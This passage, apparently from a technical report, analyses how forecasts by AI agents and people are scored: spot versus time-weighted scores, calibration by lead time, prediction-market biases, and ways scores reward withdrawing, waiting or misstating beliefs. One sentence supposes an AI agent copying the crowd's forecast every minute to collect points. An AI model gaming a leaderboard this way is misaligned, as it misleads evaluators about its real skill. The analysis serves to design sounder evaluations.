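Unless a tournament specifies otherwise, Metaculus bases its spot score on the forecast a participant has in place when the Community Prediction, the crowd's combined forecast, becomes visible. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction at the start of many tournament questions so that participants can't copy it, and the moment before it appears is the last at which everyone has had to forecast independently. The score doesn't depend on how long the forecast has been in place. Anyone who first forecasts after the Community Prediction appears gets no spot score for that question.

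In its AI tournaments, Metaculus computes the spot score when a question closes to new forecasts, so it scores each bot's final quote. This mostly avoids the usual faults of scoring the last quote, because forecasting stops well before the outcome, at a time that doesn't depend on the answer. In the tournament for the second quarter of 2025, each question stayed open to bots for only two hours, according to Metaculus. A bot could gain almost nothing by waiting, and all the bots had nearly the same news. The human professionals who answered some of the same questions had two days. If both groups started together, the professionals could use news that the bots never saw, which would partly explain the difference in their scores.

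Metaculus ranks the bots by a spot peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a bot's log score and everyone else's on the question. If a bot forecasts 80%, its only rival forecasts 60%, and the answer is YES, the bot scores 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 29 points, and the rival scores about −29. Comparing forecasters on the same question largely removes the effect of its difficulty. This was still Metaculus's main measure in early 2026, when 173 bots competed on 297 questions. Each question has only one short forecasting window, so such a tournament can't test how well a bot revises its forecasts.

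### Calibration by lead time

An evaluator can score quotes at several fixed times, such as 90, 30, 7 and 1 days before the scheduled close, and draw a separate calibration curve for each lead time (the time between the quote and the close or event). Each question contributes at most one quote to each curve, however often the agent revised its forecast. The curves could show that an agent is calibrated a week ahead but overconfident three months ahead, a difference that might not be visible in a single curve for all quotes.

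Measuring calibration at a set lead time takes many questions. An evaluator needs about 320 independent questions on which the agent said roughly 70% at that lead time to estimate, within five percentage points and with 95% confidence, how often those quotes come true. Fewer questions are available at long lead times. Bürgi and colleagues had a closing price for 46,282 contracts, a price one day earlier for 26,835, and a price ten days earlier for only 6,754.

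The remaining contracts also differ in subject from those that drop out. The most common market length in that sample is 24 hours. The short markets include bets on tomorrow's temperature or most downloaded app, which have no price ten days before closing. A difference between the one-day and ten-day curves may therefore come from the subjects rather than the lead time.

Early resolution also changes the set of open questions. In the ten-day example, the perfect forecaster's average Brier score improves from 0.240 on day 1 to 0.048 on day 10. The questions still open on day 10 are easier because nearly all of them will resolve NO. The forecaster's only new information about them is that the event hasn't happened yet.

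Following the same questions throughout solves this problem only if they can't resolve early. The 6,983 questions still open on day 8 all had a quote of 40% on day 1, and only 14% of them resolve YES. An evaluator who checked the day-1 quotes on these questions alone would wrongly conclude that they were far too high. The method works for elections and scheduled data releases, because it is known from the start how long those questions will run.

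A study's end date can select questions in a similar way. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analysed purchases on the prediction market Polymarket whose outcomes were available by March 29, 2026. A bet from January 2024 had more than two years to resolve, but one from March 2026 had at most a few weeks. They warn that their figures for recent bets describe markets that resolved quickly. If questions can resolve early only as YES, a sample like this contains too many YES outcomes.

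### What prediction markets show

The largest body of evidence on calibration by lead time comes from prediction markets. Much of it concerns the favourite-longshot bias, in which contracts on unlikely outcomes cost too much and contracts on likely ones cost too little. On Kalshi, buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. The errors in probability are much smaller than these percentage losses. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its price is only two percentage points too high, but its buyers lose 40% of their money on average.

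Bürgi and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the gap between outcome and price on each of the ten days and at the close. The lines imply that contracts priced at 5 cents ten days before closing won about 3.5% of the time, and those priced at 5 cents at their last trade won about 3.2% of the time. For 95-cent contracts, the implied rates are about 97% and 96%. Prices became more accurate as the close approached, but their calibration did not improve, because the bias stayed about the same size.

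The measured size of the bias depends partly on what counts as one observation. Across 588 million Polymarket trades, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3% when every contract counted equally. When they grouped related contracts, such as those on each candidate in an election, and gave every group equal weight, the same purchases gained 4.1%.

The bias also varies by subject. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, sorted trades on Kalshi and Polymarket by subject and by time to closing. For each group Le fitted

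log-odds of YES = a + b × log-odds of the price,

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). In a calibrated market a is 0 and b is 1. If a is close to 0, a slope b above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. A slope of 1.83 turns a price of 70 cents into a probability of 83%, while a slope of 0.69 turns it into 64%.

| Slope on Kalshi | Under 1 hour | 12–24 hours | 2–7 days | Over a month |
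|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

Prices more than a month out are too close to 50% on every subject in the table except entertainment. The most reliable pattern is that prices on politics are too close to 50%, which is also true on Polymarket. Small differences in the table mean little, since Le estimates that roughly half of the variation in the slopes is noise.

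Polymarket data support the finding that weather markets are overconfident just before closing. Qiu and Qiu examined 1,585 daily temperature events in up to ten cities. Six hours before the temperature peak, ranges priced between 75 and 95 cents won about ten percentage points less often than their prices implied. Low-priced ranges were overpriced mainly 30 to 48 hours ahead, and by less than one point. Few prices fell in the overconfident band, so scores for the full set of temperature ranges still improved up to the last hour. The small number of such prices may also explain why a smooth correction fitted to the earlier data brought no clear improvement when they tried it on July's events.

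### The last ten minutes of a game

A market's apparent calibration can depend heavily on when its prices are recorded. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) analysed 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of basketball, baseball and ice hockey games, grouped by the time left until the market closed at the end of the game. Between four hours and half an hour before the end, prices were close to calibrated. In the final ten minutes they were too close to 50%, with a slope of 1.62 for basketball, 2.05 for baseball and 4.56 for hockey. Hockey teams priced at 10 to 40 cents almost never won, and those priced well above 50 cents almost always did.

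Moshrefi suggests that traders who had backed the losing team were overpaying for contracts on the leader as insurance. That seems backwards, since overpaying would make those contracts too expensive, and in these data they were too cheap.

Grouping trades by how long before the end of the game they were made may explain much of the pattern, because nobody knows during a close game exactly when it will end. Suppose that in each of 100 hockey games, one team is a goal behind with three minutes to play. It has a 20% chance of equalising and then an even chance of winning in overtime, so a fair price for a contract on that team is 10 cents. In the 20 games with an equaliser, overtime can push the end of the game more than ten minutes past the trade. The last-ten-minutes group would then include only trades from the other 80 games, all of which the trailing team lost, so contracts correctly priced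 at 10 cents would appear to win 0% of the time. Baseball has a similar problem, since a rally in the last inning prolongs the game. Grouping the trades by inning or by the time on the game clock would show how much of the effect is real.

### Why distant prices drift towards 50%

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, explain how excess caution at long lead times could arise even if traders misjudge nothing. Buying a contract ties up money until the question resolves, and people prefer to have money sooner. Suppose a trader values a dollar at resolution at 1/β dollars today, with β above 1. If the trader thinks the event has probability q, they will buy at price p only if q > pβ, and will bet against the event only if 1 − q > (1 − p)β.

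At a price of 80 cents and with β = 1.1, people buy only if they believe the probability is above 88%, and bet against only if they believe it is below 78%. People therefore stay out of the market if their belief is up to eight points above the price or up to two points below it. If beliefs cluster around a typical value, more buyers than sellers stay out and the price falls. At 20 cents the opposite happens and the price rises. Longer waits mean a larger β, which moves prices further towards 50%.

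In 1,787 markets from the former exchange Intrade, most of them open for months, events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. As the model predicts, the bias toward 50 cents was stronger in prices more than 100 days from expiry.

The evidence is consistent with the theory but doesn't settle it. Page and Clemen acknowledge that calibration might also improve because more information becomes available as the event approaches. Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000, which should have weakened the effect, but the bias remained. Page and Clemen suggest that traders wanted a higher return than bank interest. Their model also predicts that nobody would buy above 1/β, or 91 cents in the example, but people did. A delay of ten days or less can't explain much of the bias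 that Bürgi and colleagues found on Kalshi.

### Which causes could affect an AI forecaster

An AI agent that only states probabilities has no money tied up, so the preference for early payment can't distort its quotes. Traders' limited budgets can't distort them either. In a market, those budgets can also pull prices towards 50%, because a fixed sum buys fewer contracts on the favourite. Kalshi's lowest price of 1 cent also distorts market prices by overstating any chance below 1%.

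Trading fees don't apply to an agent either, though they seem to explain little of the bias. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found losses on cheap contracts even in markets without reported fees, and Bürgi and colleagues fitted their lines to profits before fees.

A single AI forecaster could also make some of the errors of judgment that may distort market prices. Bürgi and colleagues could reproduce the Kalshi pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities, and an AI could overestimate them too. Page and Clemen describe another error that psychologists have found in people, who start by giving every listed outcome the same probability and then adjust too little. An agent that did this with ten candidates would start at 10% for each and end with too high a probability for the weakest. An agent that treats strong late evidence as conclusive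 could also be overconfident shortly before the outcome is known, as in the weather markets.

An agent can also pick up a purely financial bias from market prices it reads during its research. An agent that copied an 80-cent price from one of Intrade's political markets would have forecast 80% for a kind of event that happened 93% of the time. Running the same agent with and without access to market prices, and comparing its calibration at each lead time, would show how much of its underconfidence comes from the prices.

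## Averaging the score over the time each quote stood

Scoring an agent at one set time ignores its forecasts at every other time. The agent may have been accurate on the chosen evening and badly wrong for the rest of the month. Time-weighted scoring includes every quote and weights each one's score by how long the quote stood.

### The mean daily Brier score

The usual version takes one reading a day. If question j is open for n_j days, p_jt is the quote standing on day t and x_j is the outcome, the question's mean daily Brier score is

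D_j = (1/n_j) · Σ_t (p_jt − x_j)².

The ACE tournament then averaged these scores over its J questions:

(1/J) · Σ_j D_j = Σ_j Σ_t (p_jt − x_j)² / (J · n_j).

The right-hand side shows that each daily reading has a weight of 1/(J · n_j). Within a question every day counts equally, so a quote that stands for 30 days has 30 times the weight of one that stands for a day. Every question also counts equally, so a day on a ten-day question has ten times the weight of a day on a 100-day question. (ACE added up the squared errors for all the possible answers, which doubles the figures for yes/no questions.)

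According to Merkle and Hartman, competitors gave a forecast every day until the event happened or the deadline passed. On questions that can resolve early, n_j therefore depends on the outcome, and dividing by it introduces the bias shown in the two-day example. Dividing by the question's scheduled length avoids this bias.

Metaculus gives a five-day example using its Baseline score. For a yes/no question, this score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% earns 0, and a perfect forecast earns 100. In the example, the question resolves YES at the end of day 5, and the forecaster arrives on day 2.

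| Day | New forecast | Standing quote | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | −32 |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | +49 |
| 4 | none | 70% | +49 |
| 5 | 80% | 80% | +68 |

The scores add up to 134, so the average is +27. The site uses exact times instead of whole days, so a forecast that stands for an hour counts 1/24 as much as one that stands for a day.

The result in the example depends on how we treat day 4, when the forecaster did nothing, and day 1, when there was no forecast.

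### Carrying an old quote forward

On day 4, Metaculus scores the 70% from the day before. This treats the lack of an update as an unchanged opinion, but the forecaster may not have looked at the question. If an old quote p is still standing when the right probability given today's news is q, it adds (p − q)² to the day's expected Brier score.

A quote can go out of date even if there is no news. In the ten-day example, where an event has a 5% chance of happening each day, the right quote falls from 40% on the first morning to 5% on the last. A forecaster who quoted 40% and never revised it would be 35 points too high by day 10, which adds about 0.12 to that day's expected score.

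Some sites let forecasters withdraw from a question. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's now-closed site, people could quit a question and receive no scores for later days, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). Metaculus has a withdraw button and an automatic withdrawal feature, which it updated in June 2025.

Withdrawing a forecast can lower a forecaster's score. In an example from Metaculus' *FAQ*, a five-day question resolves YES. Alex says 80% throughout, Cedar says 20% from day 2, and Bailey says 60% for three days and then withdraws. Bailey's total Peer score, which compares forecasters' log scores, is +10. Keeping the 60% forecast would have added about +8 on each of the last two days and raised the total to +26, because it still scored better than the average of the other two. Withdrawing helps only when a forecaster expects the old forecast to score worse than the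 average of the others.

### Judgment and diligence

Each quote counts until the forecaster replaces it, so a time-weighted score depends on both how often the forecaster checks the news and how well it interprets it.

Suppose a question is open for 28 days and closes on a fixed date. The right probability is 50% until one piece of news, equally likely to arrive at any time, moves it to 90% or 10%. Two agents interpret news perfectly, but one checks hourly and the other weekly. The hourly agent has an expected Brier score of 0.25 before the news and 0.09 after it, or 0.17 on average over the 28 days. The weekly agent learns the news 3.5 days late on average, and its expected score is 0.4² = 0.16 higher during the delay. This raises its average over the 28 days by 3.5 × 0.16 / 28 = 0.02, to 0.19.

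An agent that checked hourly but was 14 points off in every quote would also average 0.19, since 0.14² is about 0.02. A slow agent with perfect judgment can therefore get the same score as a fast one with rather poor judgment.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a poor score comes from an old forecast or a misjudged one. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* points out that the average over time is the score a reader would expect to see at a randomly chosen moment. An old forecast serves that reader as badly as a misjudged one. But a developer deciding whether to buy a better model or run the present one more often needs to separate the two.

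The RAND site encouraged people to update their forecasts, saying that the most accurate forecasters tend to update more often than average. Time-weighted scoring would produce some of that pattern by itself. But the site counted only the last forecast of each day, which limited the advantage of checking hourly.

### Days before the first quote

An evaluator can leave out the days before a forecaster's first quote or assign them a score. Suppose a question is open for 100 days. The right probability is 60% for the first 50 days, and then news moves it to 90% or 10%. Two agents always quote the right probability, but one starts on day 1 and the other on day 51. The table shows their expected Brier scores.

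| Score for days without a quote | Starts on day 1 | Starts on day 51 |
|---|---|---|
| None (days left out) | 0.165 | 0.090 |
| Other forecasters' average, here 0.20 | 0.165 | 0.145 |
| Score of a 50% quote, 0.25 | 0.165 | 0.170 |
| Worst possible score, 1 | 0.165 | 0.545 |

Leaving out the days without an active quote makes the late agent look almost twice as good, although it knew nothing that the early one didn't. Research on human forecasters has usually left these days out. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 studies, 19 of which averaged only over the days when a forecaster had an active quote.

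The other three filled in missing days with the average score of everyone who had a forecast that day. Waiting then improves a forecaster's expected score on any day when they expect to do worse than the others. In the table, the others average 0.20 and the early agent 0.24, so waiting helps. If the others had also averaged 0.24, the two agents would have tied.

Using the score of a 50% quote for the time before a forecaster's first quote removes the reason to wait, because an honest forecast has an expected score at least as good as that of 50%. The zero in Metaculus's five-day example has the same effect on the Baseline scale. A zero on a relative score can still reward waiting. In an older tournament format, Metaculus gave forecasters a relative score of 0 for days before their first forecast, as if they had entered that day's median, so someone who expected to do worse than the median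 could gain by staying out.

### Quiet days and long questions

Averaging over time gives a day without news as much weight as a day with major news. If nearly all the news on a 100-day question comes in the last ten days, an agent's opening estimate may get 90% of the weight and its response to the news only 10%. The weights are still fair in the sense that they don't depend on the outcome, but the score reflects the agent's starting estimates much more than its revisions.

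Giving more weight to days with a lot of news coverage can reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs if the evaluator measures the coverage afterwards. Suppose a takeover bid gets three times as much coverage on a given day if it will succeed as it does if it will fail. A forecaster who believes the chance of success is 25% would then do best by quoting 50%, because the weighting multiplies their odds of 1 to 3 by three.

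A better reason to weight questions equally, regardless of length, is that it makes the average less noisy. Suppose one question is open for 100 days and nine are open for ten days each. If every day counted equally, the long question would have 53% of the weight. Assuming the questions are independent and equally uncertain, the average would be about as noisy as one based on 3.3 equally weighted questions, whereas ACE's second averaging step gives equal weight to all ten.

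Averaging the score over a question's duration gives an agent with a limited search budget a reason to neglect long questions, because a day's improvement improves the average ten times as much on a ten-day question as on a 100-day one. The scoring on the basketball site Cleaning the Glass creates the opposite incentive. A Brier score 0.1 better than the crowd's earns a point a day, which adds up to 100 points on the 100-day question and ten on the ten-day one.

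The average over questions can also mislead if the evaluator calculates it too soon. Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* imagines ten five-year questions, each with a 50% chance of resolving YES this week and otherwise certain to resolve NO after five years. An optimist forecasts 99% on all ten. A week later five have resolved, all YES, so the optimist's average score is excellent even though the other five will resolve NO. To avoid giving such early credit, Metaculus assigns questions to leaderboards mainly by their scheduled dates and keeps them there even if they close early.

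### The St. Gallen critique

Schuler and colleagues object to equal weights for a different reason. They define foresight as the ability to predict accurately "where accuracy becomes continuously more important over time". Information accumulates while a question is open, so they regard a late error as less excusable than an early one. They also object to filling in the group's average for missing days, because the group usually improves and a latecomer gets the benefit. Judging by the table above, this helps only a forecaster who would have done worse than the group.

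Some evidence supports the premise that questions get easier. niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* found that forecasts on the same question became more accurate as resolution approached, both on Metaculus and another site, PredictionBook.

The measure that Schuler and colleagues propose is

Σ_t w_t (p_t − x)² / Σ_t w_t,

where the weight w_t rises over the T days that the question is open, and days without a quote get the score of a 50% forecast. Their recommended default is w_t = t, so on a 100-day question the last day counts 100 times as much as the first, and the second half has about 75% of the weight. They also consider weights that rise with the square root of t, weights that jump halfway through, and exponential weights, w_t = eᵗ. The exponential version is close to final-quote scoring, since the last day has 63% of the weight and the last three days have 95%.

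The linear weights would help agent A, which forecast 60% for the first eight days of a ten-day question and then raised its forecast to 98% over the last two. Those two days would have about 35% of the weight instead of 20%, improving its score from 0.129 to 0.106. Agent B, which forecast 80% throughout, would still score much better, at 0.04.

Schuler and colleagues argue that a forecaster who is accurate early and inaccurate late was probably lucky at first. That is plausible for one question, but if the pattern holds over hundreds of questions, the forecaster is more likely to be good at opening estimates and bad at interpreting news. A score that weights early and late accuracy equally would reflect both.

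A better statistical argument for giving late days more weight is that they give clearer evidence of skill, because most questions are closer to settled by then. If the right probability is q and a forecaster is off by d, the expected penalty for this error is d² whatever q is, but the penalty on a single question varies around that with a standard deviation of 2d√(q(1 − q)). For a ten-point error, the standard deviation is 0.10 when q is 50% and 0.044 when q is 95%, so an evaluator would need about five times as many questions to detect the error at 50% as at 95%. Being easier to measure doesn't make late accuracy more useful, however, and *ReLiveGym* gives more credit to early forecasts.

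### Evidence for the rising weights

Schuler and colleagues tested the measure in a simulation with 200 forecasters of known skill answering ten questions that were open for 90 days. They ran it 1,000 times under each of 16 sets of conditions. Every score that took missing days into account tracked skill better than the plain average over active days. The linear, square-root and halfway-jump weights gave the most consistent results, although the average differences among the better scores were small.

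The result depends on the assumption that skilled forecasters start earlier. These weights no longer had an advantage when Schuler and colleagues removed the links between skill and the forecasters' other traits. They suggest that the measure had reflected skill partly through how long forecasters waited to start. AI agents that all start automatically when a question opens would have no such delays, so the measure would lack this information about their skill.

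They also applied the scores to 9,694 people and 498 questions from the ACE tournament. The linear-weighted score and an equally weighted score both used 50% for missing days, and regressing the first on the second gave a slope of 0.99. The slopes between the plain average and the scores that account for timing were 0.63 to 0.69. Nearly all of the change therefore came from how the scores treated missing days rather than from the rising weights.

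Schuler and colleagues prefer the linear weights partly because they gave the largest advantage to teams of superforecasters, the top 2% of participants. The coefficient was −0.85, against −0.78 with equal weights and 50% for missing days. But a larger gap isn't necessarily more accurate, since a score could also widen it by giving more credit for diligence. The treatment of missing days mattered more for the apparent benefits of probability training and ordinary teams, which appeared on the plain average but weren't detectable on any of the scores that accounted for timing.

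An earlier proposal penalized late forecasters more heavily. In *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020) imagine a two-day question that resolves YES. One forecaster says 25% on both days, and another says nothing on day 1 and 25% on day 2. They wanted the first to rank higher for having forecast on day 1, when forecasting was harder, but Good Judgment Open's relative score ranked the second higher. They proposed giving a missing day the worst possible score. The 2025 measure instead gives a missing day the score of a 50% quote, so the second forecaster again ranks higher, with 0.46 against the first's 0.56. This seems reasonable, since anyone who relied on the first forecaster was misled for twice as long.

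### Testing the weights

Rising weights are compatible with honest forecasting if the evaluator fixes them in advance. This is difficult because the weights depend on T, which Schuler and colleagues describe as the number of days a question "was forecastable". Forecasters in the tournament could revise their forecasts until resolution, so when a question resolves early, T depends on the outcome.

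In the two-day example, day 1 has a weight of 1 and day 2 a weight of 2. The day-1 quote therefore gets all the weight if the event happens on day 1, and one third of it otherwise. Of the 100 questions, 20 resolve YES on day 1, 16 resolve YES on day 2 and 64 resolve NO, so the share of the day-1 quotes' weight that falls on YES questions is

(20 + 16/3) / (20 + 80/3) = 54.3%.

The honest quote on day 1 is 36%, but a forecaster would get the best expected score by quoting 54.3%. With equal weights the best quote was 46.7%, so the rising weights make the bias worse, because they give day 1 a smaller share of the weight whenever the question stays open.

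Setting T to the scheduled length solves this. The day-1 quote then has a weight of one third on all 100 questions, and every forecaster gets the same constant score for the days after an early resolution. The version with a jump halfway through needs this correction in two places, because the date of the jump also depends on T.

### Why Metaculus averages over time

In a document on the trade-offs behind its 2023 scoring system, Metaculus wrote that it chose time-averaging because this encourages people to update, and it aims to provide accurate forecasts in real time. It said scoring a single forecast works well when everyone forecasts at the same time. It acknowledged that, under time-averaging, someone who forgets to update may get a poor score for lack of time rather than lack of judgment. Metaculus's (2025) rules for a policy tournament with RAND still use time-averaged scores and encourage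 updating, but they don't allow bots.

The document discusses four possible changes. One is a leaderboard based only on each person's last forecast before the crowd's forecast becomes visible, which usually happens after two or three days. Another is to score the forecast standing when 10% of a question's lifetime has passed. Both would reward judgment without requiring forecasters to follow the news constantly. The 10% point would have to be calculated from the scheduled lifetime, because the actual lifetime can depend on the outcome.

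A third idea was to let people exclude a question from their average before making their first forecast on it. The fourth, which Metaculus later adopted, was to weight each question by how long the person had a forecast standing.

Time-averaging can also reward forecasters who update diligently but use no judgment of their own. When Metaculus announced the system, a reader asked whether people could collect endless Baseline points by copying the crowd's forecast. Metaculus agreed that anyone who copied it at all times would score well, but said that hiding the crowd's forecast at the start of a question reduced the problem somewhat. An AI agent could copy the forecast every minute at almost no cost.

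### Comparing forecasters at the same moment

The Peer score compares forecasters at each moment, so the weights don't need to rise to account for changing difficulty. If everyone says 97% on the last day of an easy question, everyone earns zero for that day, and a latecomer gains nothing from the question having become easier.

Relative scores don't remove the effect of diligence, because an agent can do well against people who seldom update just by finding questions where their forecasts are out of date. Metaculus said one advantage of scoring at the end of the hidden period is that it "does not reward finding stale questions".

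Statistical models offer another way to adjust for difficulty. Atanasov (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, describes adjustments ranging from simple standardisation to item-response theory, which estimates people's skill and questions' difficulty together. The 2020 note by Schuler and colleagues extends an item-response model to several forecasts per person on each question. But the model measures time backwards from when the question resolved, which forecasters don't know in advance. On questions that can resolve early, the effect of the outcome could therefore appear as a change in difficulty.

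### Coverage

Coverage is the share of a question's lifetime during which a forecaster has a quote standing. Metaculus's original leaderboard averaged Peer scores over questions without weighting them by coverage. Suppose a forecaster has averaged +20 on 40 questions and joins another halfway through, again doing 20 points better than the others while active. The forecaster earns only +10 on the new question, because the first half counts as zero, and their average falls to 19.8. A forecaster who cared about the ranking would therefore have done better to skip the question.

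Since 2024, Metaculus has divided the sum of the Peer scores by the sum of the coverages. In the example, that is 810/40.5, so the average stays at +20. If the total coverage is below 30, Metaculus divides by 30 instead, which makes it hard to win with a few lucky forecasts.

However, dividing by coverage gives forecasters a reason to withdraw early. Suppose a forecaster has a Peer score of +40 during the first half of each of 100 questions, and 0 during the second half, when everyone else has caught up. Staying until the end gives an average of +20. Withdrawing halfway leaves the total unchanged but halves the coverage, so the average rises to +40 and the forecaster moves up the ranking.

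Metaculus's tournaments avoid this by adding up Peer scores without dividing by coverage. An older tournament format made coverage part of the reward and could give extra weight to the period when the crowd's forecast was hidden. If that period counted for half the coverage, someone who began forecasting after it ended could get at most 50% coverage, however short the period was.

### Fixing weights by lead time

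An evaluator who wants quiet months to count for less can decide, before a question opens, how much weight to give each lead time. On a 100-day question, for example, the last day, the six days before it, the 23 days before those and the first 70 days could each have a quarter of the weight. The last day would then count for 25% instead of 1%. These weights satisfy the condition for honest forecasting if the evaluator counts back from the scheduled close and gives everyone the same constant after an early resolution. They work less well when the scheduled close is a poor guide to when the news will arrive.

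Lead-time weights don't separate judgment from diligence either, because an old quote may still be standing during the most heavily weighted periods. With AI agents, the evaluator can prevent this by prompting every agent for a new forecast at the same lead times, with access to the same news. The weekly and hourly agents would then get the same score. To find out how much the slower schedule worsens the score in practice, the evaluator could also let each agent run on its own schedule and compare its two scores.

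## Pooling every quote into one calibration curve

Evaluators usually check an agent's calibration by drawing a calibration curve. They sort quotes into bins, such as 65% to 75%, and plot the share of each bin that resolved YES against the bin's average quote. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. An agent that frequently revises its forecasts supplies plenty of quotes, but the shape of its curve depends on which quotes the evaluator includes.

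### Three ways to fill the bins

It is easy to confuse three procedures. An evaluator can count each submitted quote once, count the standing quote once for every day the question is open, or average the agent's probabilities within each question and put only the average into a bin. Agent A forecast 60% for eight days and then 90%, 95%, 97% and 98% for half a day each. Its one question would supply these entries:

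| Procedure | Entries in the bins |
|---|---|
| Each submitted quote | one at 60%, and one each at 90%, 95%, 97% and 98% |
| Each day's standing quote, read in the evening | eight at 60%, one at 95%, one at 98% |
| Average within the question | one at 67% |

Counting submitted quotes tests whether forecasts were right when the agent made them, while counting standing quotes tests the number a reader would find on a random day. The results differ if forecasts go out of date. In the ten-day example with a 5% daily chance, suppose a forecaster says 40% on the first morning and never updates it. The submitted quotes are calibrated, since about 40% of the events happen. But questions that resolve YES close early and so have fewer daily readings, which means only 25% of the readings come from questions that resolve YES.

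Both procedures satisfy the condition on weights, because the agent knows when it is giving a quote and everyone knows each morning whether a question is still open. With enough questions, a perfect forecaster that keeps its quotes up to date will look calibrated under either procedure, which averaging the probabilities doesn't guarantee.

### Why averaged probabilities look underconfident

Suppose an agent gives heads a 50% chance before a fair coin toss and 100% or 0% after seeing the result, and each quote stands for half the time the question is open. The time-weighted average is 75% if the coin lands heads and 25% if it lands tails. On a chart of these averages, events at 75% always happen and events at 25% never do, so the agent appears to be wrong by 25 percentage points even though both its quotes were right. The average could not have been known before the toss, because it includes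 a quote made afterwards.

Averaging makes any perfect forecaster look underconfident if its quotes move. Take T equally spaced quotes per question, and let Var(p_t) be the variance across questions of the quote at time t. For a perfect forecaster, the covariance of the outcome with a quote equals the variance of the quote, and the covariance of two quotes equals the variance of the earlier one. A straight line fitted to the outcomes against the average quotes therefore has the slope

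(1/T) Σ_t Var(p_t) ÷ (1/T²) Σ_s Σ_t Var(p_min(s,t)).

The variance never shrinks as the forecaster learns more. The denominator uses the earlier quote of every pair, so it can't be larger than the numerator, and the slope is at least 1. A slope above 1 means the averages are too close to 50%. In the coin example, the variance is 0 before the toss and 0.25 after it, so the slope is 0.125/0.0625 = 2.

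Averaging scores doesn't cause this problem. The coin quotes have Brier scores of 0.25 and 0, so their time-weighted average is 0.125. Scoring the average probability instead gives 0.0625, which makes the forecaster look more accurate than it was.

The mistake has affected how people see prediction markets. *Calibration City*, by the developer wasabipesto, describes a website of the same name that charts calibration for more than 130,000 markets on Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. Users could group the markets by their probability at a chosen point or by their time-weighted average probability. The averages produced S-shaped curves, as if markets were consistently too close to 50%, and people tried to explain this by traders' incentives. When the charts used the probability at each market's midpoint instead, Manifold looked almost perfectly calibrated and Kalshi looked, if anything,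 overconfident. Metaculus still looked underconfident, so averaging may not fully explain its curve.

The site also let users weight markets by trading volume or number of traders. These totals are known only at the end, so they can bias the curve if they depend on the outcome.

### How late quotes hide early errors

The usual single-number summary of a calibration curve is the expected calibration error. For each bin, the evaluator takes the absolute gap between the average quote and the share of quotes whose questions resolved YES, then averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its number of quotes.

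Suppose an agent gives 100 early quotes of 80%, of which only 60% come true. It also gives 2,000 late quotes that fall in other bins and are perfectly calibrated. The pooled calibration error is

(100 × 0.20 + 2,000 × 0) / 2,100 ≈ 0.01.

The early quotes alone have an error of 0.20, about twenty times the summary figure, so the summary would mislead anyone who used the agent for early warnings. Many agents would produce more late quotes than early ones, because news tends to arrive faster near the end and prompts more revisions.

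Errors within a single bin can also cancel. If 100 early quotes of 80% come true 60% of the time and 100 late quotes of 80% come true every time, the pooled 80% bin looks perfectly calibrated. Separate curves for each lead time would show both errors.

Live sports forecasts pose the same problem on a larger scale. *The Blown Lead Paradox* (Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026) studies the win probabilities that the broadcaster ESPN publishes during American football and basketball games. The median basketball game has 466 updates and the median football game has 175. To check calibration, the paper takes each game's probability at 20 evenly spaced points in regulation time, so that each game counts once at each point however many updates it had. The forecasts were most clearly miscalibrated late in games and at probabilities near 0% or 100%.

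### The pull of frequently revised questions

Counting every submitted quote gives the most weight to the questions that an agent revises most. Suppose an agent forecasts about 70% on 20 questions, of which 14 resolve YES. It gives one quote on each of 19 questions, but submits 30 on the other in response to minor news, all near 70%. If that question resolves YES, the 70% bin contains 43 YES quotes out of 49, or 88%. If it resolves NO, the bin contains 14 out of 49, or 29%. The agent looks badly underconfident or badly overconfident because of one outcome.

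This is noise rather than bias, because the busy question had a 70% chance of resolving YES, and 0.7 × 88% + 0.3 × 29% is 70%. But the noise is severe. If n_i is the number of quotes on question i, the effective sample size is (Σn_i)²/Σn_i² = 49²/919, or about 2.6 independent quotes, compared with 20 if each question were counted once.

Dividing each quote's weight by the number of quotes on its question reduces the noise but can introduce bias. An agent monitoring a possible coup may revise far more often if one is coming, so its opening quote would get less weight when the answer is YES. Reading the standing quote on a fixed schedule avoids this, provided the evaluator divides each reading's weight by the question's scheduled length.

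The weights in the calibration curve should also match those in the score. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, use data from ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters. Some of its questions have several parts, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities or only in one. Their Brier score weights every question equally, but their calibration error weights every part equally, so a question with four parts counts four times as much towards calibration as a question with one. An agent could improve on one measure and get worse on the other only because the two measures weight the questions differently.

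### Splitting a weighted score

Merkle and Hartman's extension of Murphy's decomposition solves this mismatch by using the same weights throughout. For yes/no questions it has five steps.

1. Give quote i a weight w_i, with all the weights adding up to 1. The ACE weights were 1/(J · n_j), for J questions open for n_j days each.
2. Round the quotes so that every quote in bin k has the same value, f_k.
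3. Add up the weights in each bin to get the bin's weight, W_k.
4. Find the weighted share of each bin that resolved YES: o_k = Σ w_i x_i / W_k, adding over the quotes in the bin.
5. Find the weighted share of all quotes that resolved YES: b = Σ w_i x_i.

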